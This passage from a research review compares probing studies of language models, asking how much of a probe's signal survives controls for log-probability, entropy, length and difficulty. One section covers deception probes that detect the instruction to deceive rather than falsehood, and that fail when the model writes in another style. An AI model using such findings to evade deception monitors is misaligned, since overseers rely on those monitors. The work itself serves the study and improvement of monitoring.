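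The two kinds of conflict case, endorsed wrong answers and rejected right answers, also come mostly from different questions. Of the 2,307 mathematics problems that Lu kept, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed both its right and its wrong answer on 1,656. It rejected the right answer and endorsed the wrong one on only 63. Most of its endorsed wrong answers therefore come from problems where it endorsed both answers, and a direction could separate them from rejected right answers by detecting how easy or familiar the problem seemed.

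Lu's analysis fits a separate intercept for each question, which addresses much of this objection because familiarity with a question can't explain differences between two answers to it. Scores along the self-judgement direction still rose with self-judgement, with coefficients of .41 to .72. However, this analysis doesn't adjust for log-probability, and the regression that does has no separate intercepts. A single regression with both would be a better test.

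Lu also tested only four models, all small by current standards, and only linear directions computed from averages. A nonlinear probe, or one trained on conflict cases, might follow correctness better. He didn't intervene on the activations, so the results show what the directions are associated with, but not what the models use to judge their answers.

### Deception probes barely change without entropy

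The experiments most similar to Lu's have controlled for quantities related to log-probability, or for other features of an answer. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to detect deception in four Gemma 3 models. He used three datasets: factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, role-play that called for deception, and answers that contradicted the model's own estimated belief. The probes had AUROCs close to 1 on the kind of data they were trained on.

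Kumar tested whether the probes were really detecting entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. He measured entropy with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation directly into next-token probabilities, as if it came from the last layer. He then removed the variance associated with entropy from the activations. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, this lowered the AUROC by at most .0038, from .9990 to .9952. The rank correlation between probe score and entropy was never stronger than .454, and its sign varied.

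Entropy doesn't explain these probes' success, but it is a poor substitute for log-probability. It measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, whereas log-probability measures how likely the chosen words were. A likely lie and a likely truth can have the same entropy. The logit lens may also have been nearly useless at some of these layers. In eight of the 12 combinations, the average entropy was above 10.7. If Kumar measured it in nats, the maximum for Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens is 12.5, so the probabilities were spread over a huge number of tokens and contained little information about what the model was about to write.

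Another of Kumar's tests shows that the surviving signal was not falsehood. When he told the models to give a false answer to a factual question, 29% to 41% of the responses, depending on the model, still contained the right answer. If the probe detected false statements, it should have scored these failed lies like honest answers. But the probe for the 4-billion-parameter model separated them from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of .999, compared with .998 for successful lies. For the largest model, the figures were .998 for failed lies and 1.000 for successful ones. Kumar checked only for the wording of the reference answer, so he misclassified some responses, but those errors could hardly explain such similar results. The probes were probably detecting the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention to follow it.

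The probes also depended on style, which the entropy control had not revealed. When Kumar told the largest model to write in eight different styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's, the average AUROC fell to .485. Probes he trained on four of the styles averaged .983 on the other four, so a better training set fixed most of the problem.

### Confidence explains much of a loss probe's signal

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found a much larger effect, but his probes' target is closer to log-probability. They predict the loss on each token of ordinary text, which is the negative log-probability of the actual next token. He asked whether the activations at a middle layer contain information about the loss beyond what the model's confidence reveals.

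For the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, the rank correlation between probe score and loss was .514. The partial correlation was .289 after controlling for the probability of the model's top choice, and adding the size of the activation as a control made no difference. Also controlling for the entropy of the next-token distribution lowered it to .211.

Carmichael also checked whether a curved relation could explain the correlation of .289 that remained after the linear control. He trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the top choice's probability and the size of the activation, and used its predictions as the control instead. The correlation was then slightly higher, at .319, so a poorly fitting straight line doesn't explain the remaining correlation.

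We should expect a large drop here. When the model's top choice is the word that actually comes next, the loss is the negative log of that choice's probability, so the target and the control carry the same information. A truth label has no such built-in connection with the model's confidence.

The amount removed also varied between models, although Carmichael used the same kind of probe and target for all of them. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and activation size removed an average of 60% of the correlation, ranging from 44% in GPT-2 to 76%. The remaining correlation also differed between models of similar size. It was .263 for Qwen 2.5 3B and .091 for Llama 3.2 3B, and the results from repeated training runs of the probes did not overlap.

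The partial correlation can change even within one model as it trains. In Pythia 1.4B, an open model with published checkpoints, it fell from .314 early in training to .106 by the end, although the model had become much better at predicting text. The slightly smaller Pythia 1B ended at .246. A low result after adjustment can therefore reflect the model's architecture and training, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

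The surviving signal doesn't seem to be truth either, and Carmichael doesn't claim that it is. He tested probes trained on Wikipedia text on TruthfulQA, where false answers read as naturally as true ones. The AUROCs for three models were .499, .568 and .556, where .5 is chance. The probes can detect that the next word will be hard to predict, even after accounting for the model's confidence, but this apparently helps little in telling whether a fluent sentence is false.

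### Reasoning probes and surface features

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a long chain of reasoning ends in the correct answer, a target much closer to truth. They sampled reasoning from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. Their probe is a small transformer that reads the hidden states at each step, so it is more flexible than the linear probes discussed so far. At the final step, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of .814 for the smaller model and .809 for the larger.

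The researchers then regressed five variables out of the probe's score, including the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem. The AUROCs fell to .729 and .722. This regression controlled for surface features and difficulty but not for likelihood. Zenn and Geiping's results suggest that difficulty also affects log-probability, so removing log-probability would probably remove some of the same signal, but we can't infer from this drop how it would have changed the AUROCs.

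A classifier that didn't use hidden states achieved much of the probe's success. It used 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, and had AUROCs of .778 and .773. The probe did significantly better, but by less than the .05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that it used information from the hidden states.

The meaning of the probe's score also depended on its training. The researchers continued each wrong chain of reasoning many times from different points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. Some chains were ruined at one step, after which every continuation failed, while others remained recoverable to the end. For the larger model, the probe gave a predicted probability of at least one half to 81% of the ruined chains but only 47% of the recoverable ones. A second probe, trained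 partly on the success rates of these continuations, reversed the order. A randomly chosen ruined chain outscored a recoverable one 76% of the time with the first probe and 40% of the time with the second, although both probes used the same hidden states. The training methods differed in several ways, so the difference in labels alone may not explain the reversal.

A probe can also detect an error in a problem without predicting whether the model's answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probes recognized the corrupted problems with AUROCs above .98 on every model they tested, far above next-token entropy and similar measures. But among the corrupted problems, the same probes were close to chance at predicting which would end in a wrong answer. A probe that beats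 uncertainty measures at detecting errors in the prompt is therefore only weak evidence that it can predict whether the model's own answer is true.

### Why these results don't give one survival rate

The table shows why we can't use these studies to estimate what percentage of a probe's signal typically survives the removal of log-probability.

| Study | What the probe predicts | What the researchers removed | Measure | Before | After |
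|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | Self-judgement and correctness | Mean log-probability and length of the response | Contrast of two AUROCs | .138 to .761 | .180 to .751 |
| Kumar | Instructed deception | Entropy at a middle layer | AUROC, largest drop | .9990 | .9952 |
| Carmichael | Loss on the next token | Confidence, then entropy | Rank correlation | .514 | .289, then .211 |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Correct final answer | Five features such as length and difficulty | AUROC | .814 and .809 | .729 and .722 |

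The measures have different scales, and even the two that use AUROC are hard to compare, because an AUROC close to 1 changes very little even when the groups move noticeably closer together. The smaller Qwen3 model's AUROC fell by .085, from .814 to .729, which is about 22 times Kumar's largest drop, from .9990 to .9952. Under the usual normality assumption, the gap between the groups shrank from 1.26 to .86 standard deviations (32%) for the Qwen3 model and from about 4.4 to 3.7 (16%) for Kumar. By this measure, the Qwen3 probe's proportional loss was only twice as large as Kumar's.

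Averaging can mislead within a single study too. The mean of Lu's eight contrasts rose only from .447 to .462 after the adjustment, even though one contrast doubled and another fell by nearly half.

The results probably differ in large part because the studies used different targets. Carmichael's correlation was with loss, which is a form of log-probability, so controlling for confidence was bound to remove much of it. Kumar's labels come from instructions to deceive, which had no consistent relation with entropy, so removing entropy could have little effect on his probes.

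The choice of data also matters. Subhnil and colleagues pooled problems of varying difficulty, so controlling for difficulty should lower their probe's AUROC. Lu took one right and one wrong answer from each question, which balanced question difficulty between right and wrong answers. The endorsed and rejected answers were not balanced this way, which may be one reason his contrasts moved in both directions.

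Finally, controlling for a weak measure of the confound removes little, even if the confound matters. This could apply to Kumar's entropy at middle layers and to Lu's log-probabilities averaged over long mathematical reasoning. Carmichael's controls come from the model's final output, so they measure its confidence about each token much more directly.

Of these four studies, only Lu's removed log-probability itself, and his contrast measures how well two directions follow self-judgement. So none of the four estimates how much of an ordinary truth probe's AUROC would remain after regressing out log-probability.
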